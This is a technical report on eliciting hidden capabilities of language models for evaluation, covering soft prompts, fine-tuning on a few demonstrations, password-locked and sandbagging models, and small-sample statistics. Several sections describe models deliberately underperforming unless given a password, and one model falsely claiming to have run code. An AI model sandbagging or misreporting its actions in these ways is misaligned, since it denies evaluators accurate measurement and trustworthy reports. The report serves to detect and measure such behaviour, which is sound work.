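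Full fine-tuning taught the first model to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy. On the counting task, LoRA reached 92% in a four-layer model, while a prefix with the same number of parameters got 0%. The prefixes could select a skill the model already had or combine two of them, but they couldn't teach it a new one.

This makes teaching less of a concern for soft prompts than for fine-tuning. If a soft prompt raises the score on held-out items, the model probably already had most of the necessary skills.

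The theory is weaker for large models. A prefix in one layer can alter the attention in the next, though only in restricted ways. Petrov and colleagues leave open how far their results apply to models trained on huge datasets. Such models have so many skills that "combining existing skills" could include many tasks, even some that no text prompt would get them to do. The results also don't necessarily hold for soft prompts placed after part of the input, as in the object-detection study.

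*Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) trained a soft prompt to make a GPT-OSS model imitate a version of itself that had been further trained in mathematics. On 200 of the further-trained model's solutions, the soft prompt closed 86.8% of the gap between the two models' next-word probabilities, while written instructions, including one to check the work, closed at most 2.1%. The soft prompt mainly made the model question its intermediate results more often, which looks more like eliciting a habit than teaching mathematics.

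Nobody can confirm this by reading the soft prompt. In every model tested, 84% to 100% of the trained vectors were still closest to the word they started from. Anyone can see the narrow rule in a text prompt that tells the model to choose the mail server, but with a soft prompt, the evaluator has to rely on held-out scores and controls such as training on random labels.

Petrov and colleagues also suggest that if a model can't be prefix-tuned for a task, it probably lacks a skill the task needs. That inference is risky, because the tuning may have failed for other reasons. Some of the mid-sized T5 models that Lester and colleagues tested scored 0% on many tasks because they never learned to output a valid label, and instead copied parts of the input or returned nothing. This happened because their original training had not included ordinary continuous text, and some further training on such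 text helped.

### Prompt length as a measure of accessibility

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes measuring how accessible a behavior is by the number of vectors needed to produce it. For a model $M$, a task with data $D$ and a target loss $T$, the *conditional distance* is

$$C(M, D, T) = \min\{n : L(M, D, n) \le T\}$$

where $L(M, D, n)$ is the loss after fitting a soft prompt of $n$ vectors. A behavior that takes one vector is close to what the model does anyway. One that takes hundreds needs very precise input, so a user is unlikely to trigger it by accident. Where no target loss suggests itself, Nordby looks for the length at which extra vectors stop helping.

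He tested this on Pythia, a family of small open language models. The tasks included predicting ordinary text, finding a path across an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles, and predicting moves in chess games. The table shows the loss for the model with 160 million parameters.

| Vectors | Ordinary text | Pathfinding | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.99 | 3.80 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.08 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
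| 16 | 3.00 | 0.59 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 3.00 | 0.61 | 1.01 |
| 256 | – | – | 0.94 |
| 1,024 | – | – | 0.91 |

As Nordby expected, the soft prompt didn't help with ordinary text, because the original training had already optimized the model for that task. Pathfinding stopped improving at around 16 vectors, while chess kept improving up to 1,024. The shortest tested prompt that brought the chess loss to 1.0 or lower had 256 vectors for this model and 512 for a model less than half its size.

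A low loss doesn't always mean the model has the skill. Even with the best soft prompts, the models struggled to produce legal chess moves. Nordby thinks the soft prompts mostly improved surface features, such as the notation of the moves.

Nordby measured all these losses on held-out data. For chess, he trained on games from November 2023 and evaluated on games from December. Training never completed a full pass through any dataset, so the soft prompts had little opportunity to memorize examples. He attributes the slightly worse pathfinding result with 64 vectors to stopping training too early. Most of his runs had not converged, so the true distances may be shorter than the measured ones.

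With 16 examples, the measure could err in the opposite direction and make the behavior look much more accessible than it is, because a few vectors might bring the training loss below the target by memorizing the answers. An evaluator with so few examples would have to compute the loss on held-out items, as Nordby did.

### Separating knowledge from answer format

*Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation* (Erkan, Boll and colleagues, 2026) uses soft prompts for the narrower purpose of keeping models from losing points for answering in the wrong format. This problem affects base models most because they have not yet been trained to follow instructions.

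Erkan's post of the same title for the AI company Aleph Alpha gives an example from grade-school math. The scoring program looks for the answer after four hash signs. The base model reaches the correct answer, 16, but writes it without the signs, then repeats the question and gives wrong answers, so it gets no credit.

Erkan and colleagues train ten vectors on the training part of each benchmark for only 80 steps, or about 640 examples, and then apply them to the test part. To see what the training changes, they score knowledge and format separately. On multiple-choice questions, the model gets credit for knowledge if it assigns the highest probability to the right option. On open questions, another language model judges whether the right answer appears anywhere in the response.

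Across seven models and seven datasets, the share of answers in the correct format rose to between 90% and 100%, while accuracy on knowledge stayed flat. Multiple-choice formats took about 40 training steps and open questions about 80. *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* similarly reports that, in fine-tuning, models begin to overfit to a task's format at the very start of training. Format seems to be among the first things a model learns, so a short run can correct it before training changes much else.

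The flat knowledge scores are good evidence that brief tuning reveals ability without adding to it. They also show the method's limits for safety testing, because an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do may need a longer run, which could also bring out habits such as checking intermediate results. A longer run is more likely to overfit, and she would have to find her own stopping point because the 80-step limit comes from curves for these seven datasets. She would probably also have far fewer than 640 examples.

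### Who can fit a soft prompt

Prompt tuning requires inserting vectors in place of ordinary embeddings and computing gradients through the whole model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can do this, including someone who stole the weights. Outside evaluators of closed models can usually only send text and receive text. Nordby therefore expects the method to be most useful to developers and the outside evaluators they authorize.

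A developer could offer the fitting as a service without handing over the weights. IBM's *Prompt tuning* documentation describes such a service, in which the customer runs a tuning experiment and then sends questions to the tuned model.

An evaluator can also turn a soft prompt into words. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* asked the model, with the soft prompt in place, to describe the objects it was looking for, and condensed the descriptions into one written instruction. That instruction did about as well as the best text-search method, which scored 12.5, so it lost some of the soft prompt's advantage. An evaluator could fit a soft prompt on an open model and try the resulting text on a closed one, but the study tested the text only on the model that had produced it, so she would need to check on held-out items that it also helps the closed model.

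## Fine-tuning on a handful of demonstrations

Fine-tuning changes the model's own weights by gradient descent, the same kind used to fit a soft prompt. An evaluator with only a few demonstrations may train on them hundreds of times, after which the model can usually repeat them word for word. In several experiments, models that had memorized their demonstrations also solved many more new problems than before fine-tuning, even though such memorization looks like extreme overfitting.

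### How memorizing can help on new problems

Fine-tuning raises the probability that the model assigns to the demonstrated answers. It can do this by memorizing those answers, which doesn't help on other problems, or by making the model more inclined to give good answers in general. If the model already has the skill, the second change can be small. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95% of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one.

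Suppose a model can solve math problems well but usually imitates a poor solver. The evaluator has one demonstration, a correct solution of 400 tokens. At first the model gives each token a probability of 0.3, so the total loss is 400 × (−ln 0.3) = 482. If training switches the model to solving problems well, the probability rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 89. Memorizing the exact text removes the remaining 89. Most of the improvement comes from a change that also helps on new problems, and memorizing the text doesn't have to undo that change.

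Training on a multiple-choice answer pushes the model much less strongly toward that switch. If the model goes from guessing among four options to giving the right one a probability of 0.7, the loss falls from 1.39 to 0.36. If the right answer is "B", learning to always answer "B" would lower the loss just as well. With these invented numbers, the skill would have to be used on about 380 such questions to reduce the loss as much as it does on the one long solution.

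### Tests with a known hidden ability

Nobody knows the best score that elicitation could reach with an ordinary model. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this problem by training models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password showed what the model could do. They then fine-tuned these *password-locked* models without the password and measured how much of the hidden performance came back.

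They set aside 10% of each task's problems for training the weak model, 40% for installing the lock, 30% for elicitation and 20% for validation. The last two columns follow from those percentages.

| Task | Source of good demonstrations | Problems | For elicitation | For validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | GPT-4 | 3,837 | about 1,150 | about 770 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | GPT-4 | 12,500 | 3,750 | 2,500 |
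| Explaining a mistake in code | Reference explanations | 3,726 | about 1,120 | about 750 |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Correct answers | 15,439 | about 4,630 | about 3,090 |

On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. The multiple-choice task needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that whole responses carry more information than multiple-choice answers and are harder to memorize. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, one of the researchers, likewise says in his talk *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation* that each MMLU question supplies basically one token of information.

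On the code-explanation task, scores improved quickly but stayed well below the password score, probably because the demonstrations were too weak. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own answers, had raised the hidden ability above the level of the reference explanations used as demonstrations. When Greenblatt and colleagues used explanations from their strongest model instead, they recovered nearly all of the hidden performance.

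For the single-demonstration results, the researchers tried 256, 512 and 1,024 passes and kept the number with the best average test score over three runs. Choosing by test score probably inflated the results very little, because on 2,500 math problems the best of three equally good settings would score less than 1 point too high on average. But an evaluator with only a few examples could not choose this way, and might stop training at the wrong time and under-elicit the model.

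*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) avoids such leakage by taking demonstrations from 400 held-out MMLU questions and tuning every method's settings only on those questions. It still treats fine-tuning on a few correct demonstrations as a strong baseline.

Hofstätter and colleagues also tested password-locked models and found that fine-tuning worked best. Few-shot prompting and writing the beginning of the model's answer worked moderately well, while steering the model by altering its internal activations was ineffective.

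### Poor and narrow demonstrations

Adding more demonstrations did not make up for poor ones. When Greenblatt and colleagues used solutions by Llama-7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their scores with the password. Some of Llama-7B's errors may have been too hard for the locked models to imitate.

An evaluator could easily mistake such a result for the limit of the model's ability. Greenblatt and colleagues say that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, in which the company tried to elicit dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The problem could get worse once models surpass the people or models that supply the demonstrations.

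Reinforcement learning can sometimes overcome this limit because it needs only a way to judge answers. It recovered most of the hidden performance on writing and explaining code when the password-locked model succeeded often enough without the password. In mathematics, it did worse when the locked model imitated a very weak solver, because the model produced too few correct answers to reinforce.

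Narrow demonstrations were less of a problem. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned on 512 demonstrations from one area, such as algebra, and tested the model on others, such as geometry. In mathematics, demonstrations from one area worked as well as demonstrations from all areas, even when the narrow set came from a single difficulty level. Training on code also helped with mathematics, and vice versa. Results on MMLU varied more by subject. Training on one area usually helped with others even when each area had its own password.

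### Memorizing weak answers

As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned the locked models on answers from the weak model that the locked models had learned to imitate. This should have taught the locked models nothing, but their accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. In some settings, training on a few of these weak answers gave higher accuracy than training on many.

In further experiments, the team locked a 7-billion-parameter math model to imitate a much smaller one, then trained it for 200 steps on two of the smaller model's solutions. Accuracy on 100 test problems rose substantially, and by more than in the earlier experiments, although the model had only memorized more of the behavior that was hiding its ability.

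The effect depended on memorizing very few answers at a time. It shrank when the team trained on 64 weak answers together, but remained when they ran 16 separate trainings on four different answers each and averaged the resulting weights. Adding random noise to the weights did not produce the effect, so it is unlikely to come from damage to the lock alone.

A weak solution still contains many words that a good solver would write, which may explain part of the effect. Training only on words that were more likely under the weak behavior than under the strong one roughly halved the effect, and the rest remains unexplained. The team described the results as preliminary, and the effect was much weaker in a similar model built for coding.

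Two weak solutions are very unlikely to have taught the model to solve the other test problems, so the gain must have come from ability it already had. This effect accounts for only a small part of the main results, because good demonstrations raised scores much more than weak ones did.

### What a perfect fit indicates

Fine-tuning on a few long demonstrations normally ends with the model fitting them perfectly. Such a fit is usually a warning sign, but here it indicates little about performance on new problems. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found the same with hundreds of demonstrations. They trained base models on worked solutions for a fixed 51,200 steps, so models that made more passes over their data saw fewer different solutions. The table gives average accuracy on two years of the AIME mathematics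 competition and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Passes × solutions | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 × 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 × 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 × 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 × 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

With 32 passes, all three models predicted every token of the training solutions they were checked on. Olmo3-7B's accuracy had leveled off by then and stayed flat. Qwen3-4B's accuracy was already past its peak after 16 passes, and it lost most of its gain by 128. The decline may come from the extra repetition or the smaller variety of solutions, since both changed together.

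Much of the improvement came from the model learning, through repetition, to finish long solutions. Olmo3-7B completed only 24% of its responses within the length limit after one training pass, compared with about 89% after 32. An evaluator who stopped after one pass might have mistaken the unfinished answers for a lack of mathematical ability.

The loss on held-out solutions was a poor guide to when to stop training. It rose substantially with more passes over the demonstrations while Olmo3-7B's accuracy improved, because the model assigned more probability to its own way of writing a solution, which differed from the held-out text. When the demonstrations are long solutions rather than short labels, the evaluator should therefore check whether the model's final answers are right.

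Even those checks can miss harm caused by repetition. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on its own correct solutions to math problems, so the training taught it nothing new. One copy was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each. A third was trained on the same 579 problems as the first, but with a different solution each time a problem was repeated.

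| Training solutions | Held-out accuracy after this training | After further training on everyday instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 579, repeated | 95.4% | 86.0% |
| 4,480, seen once | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| 579 problems, new solution each time | 94.6% | 95.0% |

All three copies looked equally good at first, but the unrelated training harmed only the one that had memorized its solutions. In a harsher test that cut this copy's accuracy to 59.3%, five further updates on mathematical reasoning restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, so the ability was still there. The size of the loss varied widely between runs. An evaluator who trains an elicited model further, perhaps to make it use tools, should therefore repeat the original test afterwards.

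Sheikh also tried a synthetic skill that the base model could not perform within a fixed answer length. On this skill, the clearest drawback of repetition was that the model learned less.

### A single demonstration in a larger model

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest in which researchers at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested the method on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. One team built five models, two of which concealed what they could do, or *sandbagged*, by underperforming unless they received a password. The other team had to find those two. For each model and task it tested, this team fine-tuned the model for many passes on a single successful transcript from Claude Opus 4.

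Fine-tuning on a handful of demonstrations raised the scores of Cedar, a model that hid its ability on many tasks, above the scores it got when given its password. Oak, the other sandbagging model, hid its ability only on Intercode CTF, a set of hacking challenges. The searching team ran out of time to train Oak on these challenges, but doing so in a later test raised its score by about 35 points. The password raised it by only 13 points, so the training did more than undo the deliberate hiding.

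Honest models also improved, in two cases by 10 points, which made it hard to tell which models were sandbagging. Such gains are useful for measuring capability because they reveal ordinary under-elicitation. They may be somewhat overstated, though, because the team chose the number of passes that gave the biggest gain on the evaluation itself.

Memorization can produce a misleading score even in new games of tic-tac-toe. After training on one winning game, most models won nearly every time. The computer opponent always made the same replies, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had memorized. Testing against an opponent that varied its moves would show whether the model could play.

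Cedar's result was more convincing. Training it on one science answer raised its tic-tac-toe score from 59% to 100%. That answer contained no winning moves, so Cedar must already have been able to win.

Training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking score, although Greenblatt and colleagues had found that training on one subject could restore abilities in others with separate passwords. So if an evaluator has demonstrations only for public tasks, and training on them doesn't improve the model's performance on her private tasks, that is only weak evidence that the model can't do the private tasks.

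### Naturally hidden abilities

Password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models whose abilities are hidden for other reasons, because their training included many good answers to prompts with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore consider their results less informative about accidental under-elicitation than about deliberate sandbagging. The lock may also be easier to remove because they added it to an already trained model. In a toy task, very small models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover the same performance.

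Some evidence comes from behavior that nobody hid on purpose. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. The behavior did not appear on their test prompts, and earlier researchers had found it only through a large search for prompts. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of the behavior, but updated only a random subset of the trainable parameters. They then divided the model's score on held-out prompts by its score after unrestricted training.

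With 5% of the parameters trained, this ratio was 0.64 for false claims about running code. It was 0.00 for lashing out at the user and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that the earlier search had not found. The difference disappeared with too few parameters, because the model learned nothing, and with all of them, because it learned all three behaviors. The test therefore needs other behaviors for comparison and a suitable limit on training.

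The model could already make such false claims but rarely did. Eliciting a difficult skill, such as breaking into a computer system, may take more than changing what the model is inclined to do, so a handful of demonstrations could fail even though the model has much of the necessary knowledge.

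## Splitting the items and measuring the gap

Before fitting, an evaluator has to decide how many items to use for it and how many to hold out for scoring. In a small collection, there may be too few items to fit well and too few to score reliably.

### The three-way split

In its 2026 guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing the items into three sets as a starting point.

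| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 items | Trying things out by hand and reading the model's answers |
| Tuning | 70% to 80% of the items | Choosing prompts, settings and other parts of the elicitation |
| Evaluation | 20% to 30% of the items | The final score only |

No item may be in more than one set, and the evaluator shouldn't look at the evaluation set while she tunes. If a benchmark has no split, she makes her own and records how she assigned the items. These precautions guard against tuning on the reported items, a mistake the Network strongly warns about.

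The percentages are only a rule of thumb. The Network explains in a footnote that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set is typically what matters, so someone with a very large collection need not tune on 70% of it. The precision of the final score also depends on the number of items, not the percentage. This table gives the standard error for a model that solves half the tasks.

| Items in all | 20% for evaluation | Standard error | 30% for evaluation | Standard error |
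|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | 17.7 points | 12 | 14.4 points |
| 100 | 20 | 11.2 points | 30 | 9.1 points |
| 400 | 80 | 5.6 points | 120 | 4.6 points |
| 2,000 | 400 | 2.5 points | 600 | 2.0 points |

The rule works well for 2,000 items, but no single split of 40 items gives both good tuning and a precise score. On eight evaluation items, a model with a true accuracy of 50% will score 25% or less, or 75% or more, about 29% of the time. Keeping 20 of the 40 items for evaluation would reduce the standard error to 11 points but leave fewer items for choosing a prompt. In Hu and Tang's experiment on classifying questions, a small selection set led to much worse prompts.

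### How precisely an evaluator can measure the gap

The generalization gap compares scores on two different sets of items, so it contains the sampling error of both. If the fitted prompt scores $S_T$ on $n_T$ tuning items and $S_E$ on $n_E$ evaluation items, the standard error of the gap is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{S_T(1-S_T)}{n_T} + \frac{S_E(1-S_E)}{n_E}}$$

With 30 tuning items, eight evaluation items and scores near 50%, this comes to 20 points.

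Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a difference of a given size. Applied to two separate sets of $n$ items each, with scores near 50%, it becomes

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.25 + 0.25)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the true difference. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. For a gap of 10 points, $n$ is about 390, so the evaluator needs about 780 items in total. Halving the gap to 5 points quadruples that number. With 30 tuning items and eight evaluation items, the evaluator could detect a gap this reliably only if it were about 56 points or more. An evaluator who finds no significant gap on such a split has learned very little about whether she overfitted.

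The gap is steadier when averaged over many fits than in single runs. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, ran a prompt optimizer on five benchmarks with two models, using a few dozen items at most to choose each prompt. Over the 17 runs that returned a new prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the items used for choosing and 5.2 points on test items, so about a third of the apparent improvement did not carry over. Accuracy rose on the items used for choosing in 12 of the 17 runs, but in three of those 12 it fell on the test items, by one item each time.

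### Comparing two prompts on the same items

The elicitation gain is easier to measure than the gap because the fitted and baseline prompts are tested on the same evaluation items. Both prompts tend to fail on hard items and succeed on easy ones, so differences in item difficulty largely cancel out.

In the invented example from the start of this report, the model solved 19 of 50 evaluation items with the baseline prompt and 29 with the fitted prompt. Suppose the individual results were as follows.

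| | Fitted prompt right | Fitted prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 16 | 3 |
| Baseline wrong | 13 | 18 |

Mitra and Mahmud call the 13 items that became correct *recoveries* and the three that became wrong *regressions*. With $R$ recoveries and $G$ regressions among $n$ items, the gain is $(R - G)/n$, and its standard error is about

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{R + G - \frac{(R-G)^2}{n}}$$

The gain is 20 points with a standard error of 7.5, which gives a 95% interval of 5 to 35 points. If the evaluator had only the two totals and treated them as results on separate items, the standard error would be 9.8 points and the interval 1 to 39.

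She can also run a test that doesn't rely on a normal approximation. If the prompts were equally good, each of the 16 changes would be equally likely to be a recovery or a regression. A split at least as lopsided as 13 to 3, in either direction, would then occur about 2% of the time.

With eight evaluation items, the same test can detect only a very large gain. To reach the usual 5% threshold, the fitted prompt would need at least six recoveries and no regressions, a gain of at least 75 points.

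Mitra and Mahmud recommend reporting recoveries and regressions because a small net change can hide many individual ones. When GPT-4.1 mini judged whether courtroom statements were hearsay, the optimized prompt raised the number of correct answers from 35 to 36 out of 49. Seven items recovered and six regressed, for a net gain of 2 percentage points with a standard error of about 7. On an instruction-following benchmark, the same model went from 18 to 28 correct out of 42, with 12 recoveries and two regressions. The gain was 24 points, with a standard error of 8.

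Some score changes come from randomness in the model's answers and would occur even if the prompt stayed the same. In one case, a model given the same prompt twice solved four of 30 competition problems the first time and three the second. Collecting several answers per item reduces this noise. In an example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that collecting ten answers per question instead of one would lower the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Under the same assumptions, the smallest such difference with ten answers to each of eight questions would still be about 38 points, because repeated answers don't add questions to the sample.

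### Cross-validation of the whole fitting procedure

Cross-validation lets every item contribute to both fitting and scoring, though never for the same prompt. Suppose the evaluator does her exploring on public tasks and has 40 private items for everything else. A five-fold version works like this:

1. She divides the items at random into five groups of eight.
2. She puts the first group aside and runs the entire fitting procedure on the other 32 items, including drafting the prompt, searching and deciding when to stop.
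3. She scores the resulting prompt and the baseline prompt on the eight items she put aside.
4. She does the same for each of the other four groups, starting from scratch every time.
5. She combines the results on all 40 items.

The standard error for a model near 50% drops from 18 points to about 8. The true uncertainty may be larger, since any two of the five prompts share 24 of their 32 tuning items and so may have the same flaws.

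Cross-validation also gives a fairer estimate of the gap, which is the average score on the tuning items minus the average score on the held-out groups. With a single split, one side is often harder than the other. In cross-validation, the evaluator uses each item four times for tuning and once for evaluation, so the two sides are equally hard.

The result estimates the average performance of prompts that this procedure fits to 32 such items, not the performance of any one prompt. The evaluator will probably then fit a final prompt to all 40 items, which leaves none to test it on. That prompt should do slightly better than the estimate because it was fitted to more data, but any single run can go wrong, as some of OPRO's did on chart questions.

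The evaluator may also want to choose between methods, for example demonstrations, prompt optimization and fine-tuning. If she cross-validates all three and reports the highest result, she brings back the winner's curse. *Nested cross-validation* avoids this by making the choice part of the procedure under test:

1. She puts one group of eight items aside, as before.
2. She divides the remaining 32 into four groups and cross-validates each method on them, fitting to 24 items and scoring on eight.
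3. She picks the method with the best average and fits it again to all 32 items.
4. She scores the result on the eight items from step 1.
5. She repeats steps 1 to 4 for each of the five groups.

The chosen method may differ across the five rounds, so the final figure describes the result of choosing a method this way and then using it.

| Design for 40 items | Number of fits | Items scored | What the score describes |
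|---|---|---|---|
| One split, one method | 1 | 8 | One prompt or trained model |
| Five-fold cross-validation, one method | 5 | 40 | One fitting method |
| Nested cross-validation, three methods | 65 | 40 | Choosing a method and then fitting it |

The extra fits are affordable for short questions and small models. Mitra and Mahmud logged costs of $0.21 to $4.80 for one optimization run on a single benchmark, so five runs would cost about $1 to $24. Hacking challenges that take an agent hours would cost far more.

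A person who writes prompts by hand can't use cross-validation properly, because by the second round she has already read the items she is supposed to hold out and can't forget them. The realistic choices are a single split or a second person who hasn't seen the items.

### Intervals for very small samples

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this method fails for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations, where they knew the true accuracy, intervals labeled 95% contained it only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions, and less often with smaller samples. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed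 results at random, were also too narrow.

They recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy $p$ for which the observed score $\hat{s}$ lies within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that $p$ itself implies:

$$|\hat{s} - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The Bayesian interval starts by treating all accuracies from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates them with the results. On eight items, the three intervals are:

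| Correct out of 8 | Usual interval | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 32% | 0% to 34% |
| 4 | 15% to 85% | 22% to 78% | 21% to 79% |
| 7 | 65% to 110% | 53% to 98% | 52% to 97% |

The first row matters most for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails all eight tasks, the standard error of its score is zero, so the usual formula implies certainty that the model can never succeed. The other two intervals allow for a success rate of almost a third. Miller recommends the usual interval for evaluations with many questions.

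An evaluator also needs to state what an interval estimates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has a wider interval because the benchmark is only a sample of that population. An evaluator who ran the same eight tasks a thousand times each would know the model's accuracy on those eight almost exactly but still know little about its accuracy on others. A claim that a model can't break into computer systems is about the wider population.

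### Items that come in groups

The intervals in the table assume that the items are independent. Often they aren't, because several questions concern the same text or several tasks use the same software. If a text is hard for a model, the model will probably miss several questions about it.

To allow for this, Miller uses *clustered standard errors*. For each pair of items in the same group, multiply the amounts by which their scores $s_i$ and $s_j$ differ from the average $\bar{s}$. The sum of these products goes into the formula:

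$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{\text{groups}}\sum_{i \ne j}(s_i - \bar{s})(s_j - \bar{s})}$$

If a model tends to get the items in a group right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, it tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On another reading test, it rose by only 10%.

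*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied grade-school math problems made from templates, each of which yields many variants with different names and numbers. The standard deviation of scores on 100 problems was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. In the second case, intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true score only 51% of the time.

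A standard formula from survey research approximates the loss of information. With $m$ items per group and a correlation of $\rho$ between items in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For the math problems, $\rho$ was about 0.74, which makes the factor 7.7, so the 100 problems carried about as much information as 13 independent ones. In a benchmark of programming tasks, tasks from the same software project were much less alike. There, $\rho$ was typically about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two projects carried about as much information as 26 drawn at random.

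Clustered standard errors need many groups to work, and a small evaluation has few. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow on small samples, whereas a Bayesian model of the groups did not. When Qiu resampled whole software projects, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one.

The evaluator can instead estimate $\rho$ from earlier results on the same benchmark. In Qiu's test, results from three earlier systems were nearly as useful as results from ten for predicting how much a typical new system's score would vary, though individual systems differed. A private set of tasks may have no earlier results to use.

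### How evaluation items leak into the fitting

A random split can fail when items are similar. If two hacking challenges share a vulnerability and the evaluator puts one in each set, the model may solve the second because her prompt describes the first. She should keep all tasks from one source in the same set, or in the same group when she uses cross-validation.

Such links are easy to overlook. The math templates come in an ordinary version and two harder ones, all from the same 100 questions. Qiu first split the templates separately at each level of difficulty, into one part for estimating $\rho$ and another for checking the predictions. Between 28 and 37 of the original questions, nearly all of those used for the estimate, ended up in both parts. Qiu then split the templates by original question, which left the main results unchanged. However, in the most concentrated design, the share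 of intervals containing the true value fell from 80% to 76% for a score that counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. Part of that drop may have come from having fewer distinct questions to learn from.

The evaluator can also cause leakage herself. The Network urges evaluators to read transcripts of failed runs, because average scores don't reveal refusals, misread instructions or formatting errors. That advice is sound for the exploratory and tuning sets. But if she reads transcripts from the evaluation set and then improves the prompt, those items become tuning items, and she needs new ones for the final score. She can safely read them after the last run as long as she changes nothing in response.

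Mitra and Mahmud tested what happens when all the test items leak into the optimizer's feedback. An early version of their optimizer used GPT-5 to rewrite a prompt for the hearsay task. They ran it once with the 64 test items held out and once with those items included in the feedback.

| Prompt | Correct out of 64 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 44 | 68.8% |
| Optimized with the test items kept apart | 47 | 73.4% |
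| Optimized with the test items as feedback | 61 | 95.3% |

The leak added 14 correct answers, or 22 points. Someone who saw only the second run's score would conclude that optimization had nearly solved the task, but the fair comparison showed a gain of three items. Some of the 22 points may be real, because the second run also had more examples to learn from, which may have produced a better prompt. Only a third set of items could have separated the two effects. Mitra and Mahmud report a single run of each kind.

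In their main experiments, they also searched the final prompts for eight-word strings copied from the benchmarks. They found none in 16 of 19 prompts and only generic phrases in the rest. The check is easy to run, but it can't detect paraphrases.

### Using the same evaluation set again

Each time an evaluator revises the prompt after seeing her evaluation score, a little information about the evaluation items leaks into the prompt, even if she never reads an item. This also happens when she tests each new model on the same private tasks with a prompt she improved after seeing the previous model's results.

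Research on image classifiers might suggest that this hardly matters. For years, thousands of researchers had compared models on the same ImageNet test images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested models on new images collected by the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models kept nearly the same ranking, and the better models' gains over weaker ones were even larger on the new images. If researchers had overfitted to the old test set, the later models should have lost their advantage. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

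Small evaluations lack this protection. The usual ImageNet test set has 50,000 images, so the standard error at 75% accuracy is 0.2 points. If someone tried ten equally good classifiers with independent errors and reported the best score, it would be about 0.3 points too high. With ten equally good prompts and eight items, it would be about 27 points too high. Shared errors would reduce both figures, but the small evaluation's would still be much larger.

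*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed that reusing a holdout set can badly inflate scores on it, even with thousands of examples. They generated data with random labels, so no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new data. An analyst who repeatedly used the holdout set to select features still got a classifier that scored well above 50% on that set.

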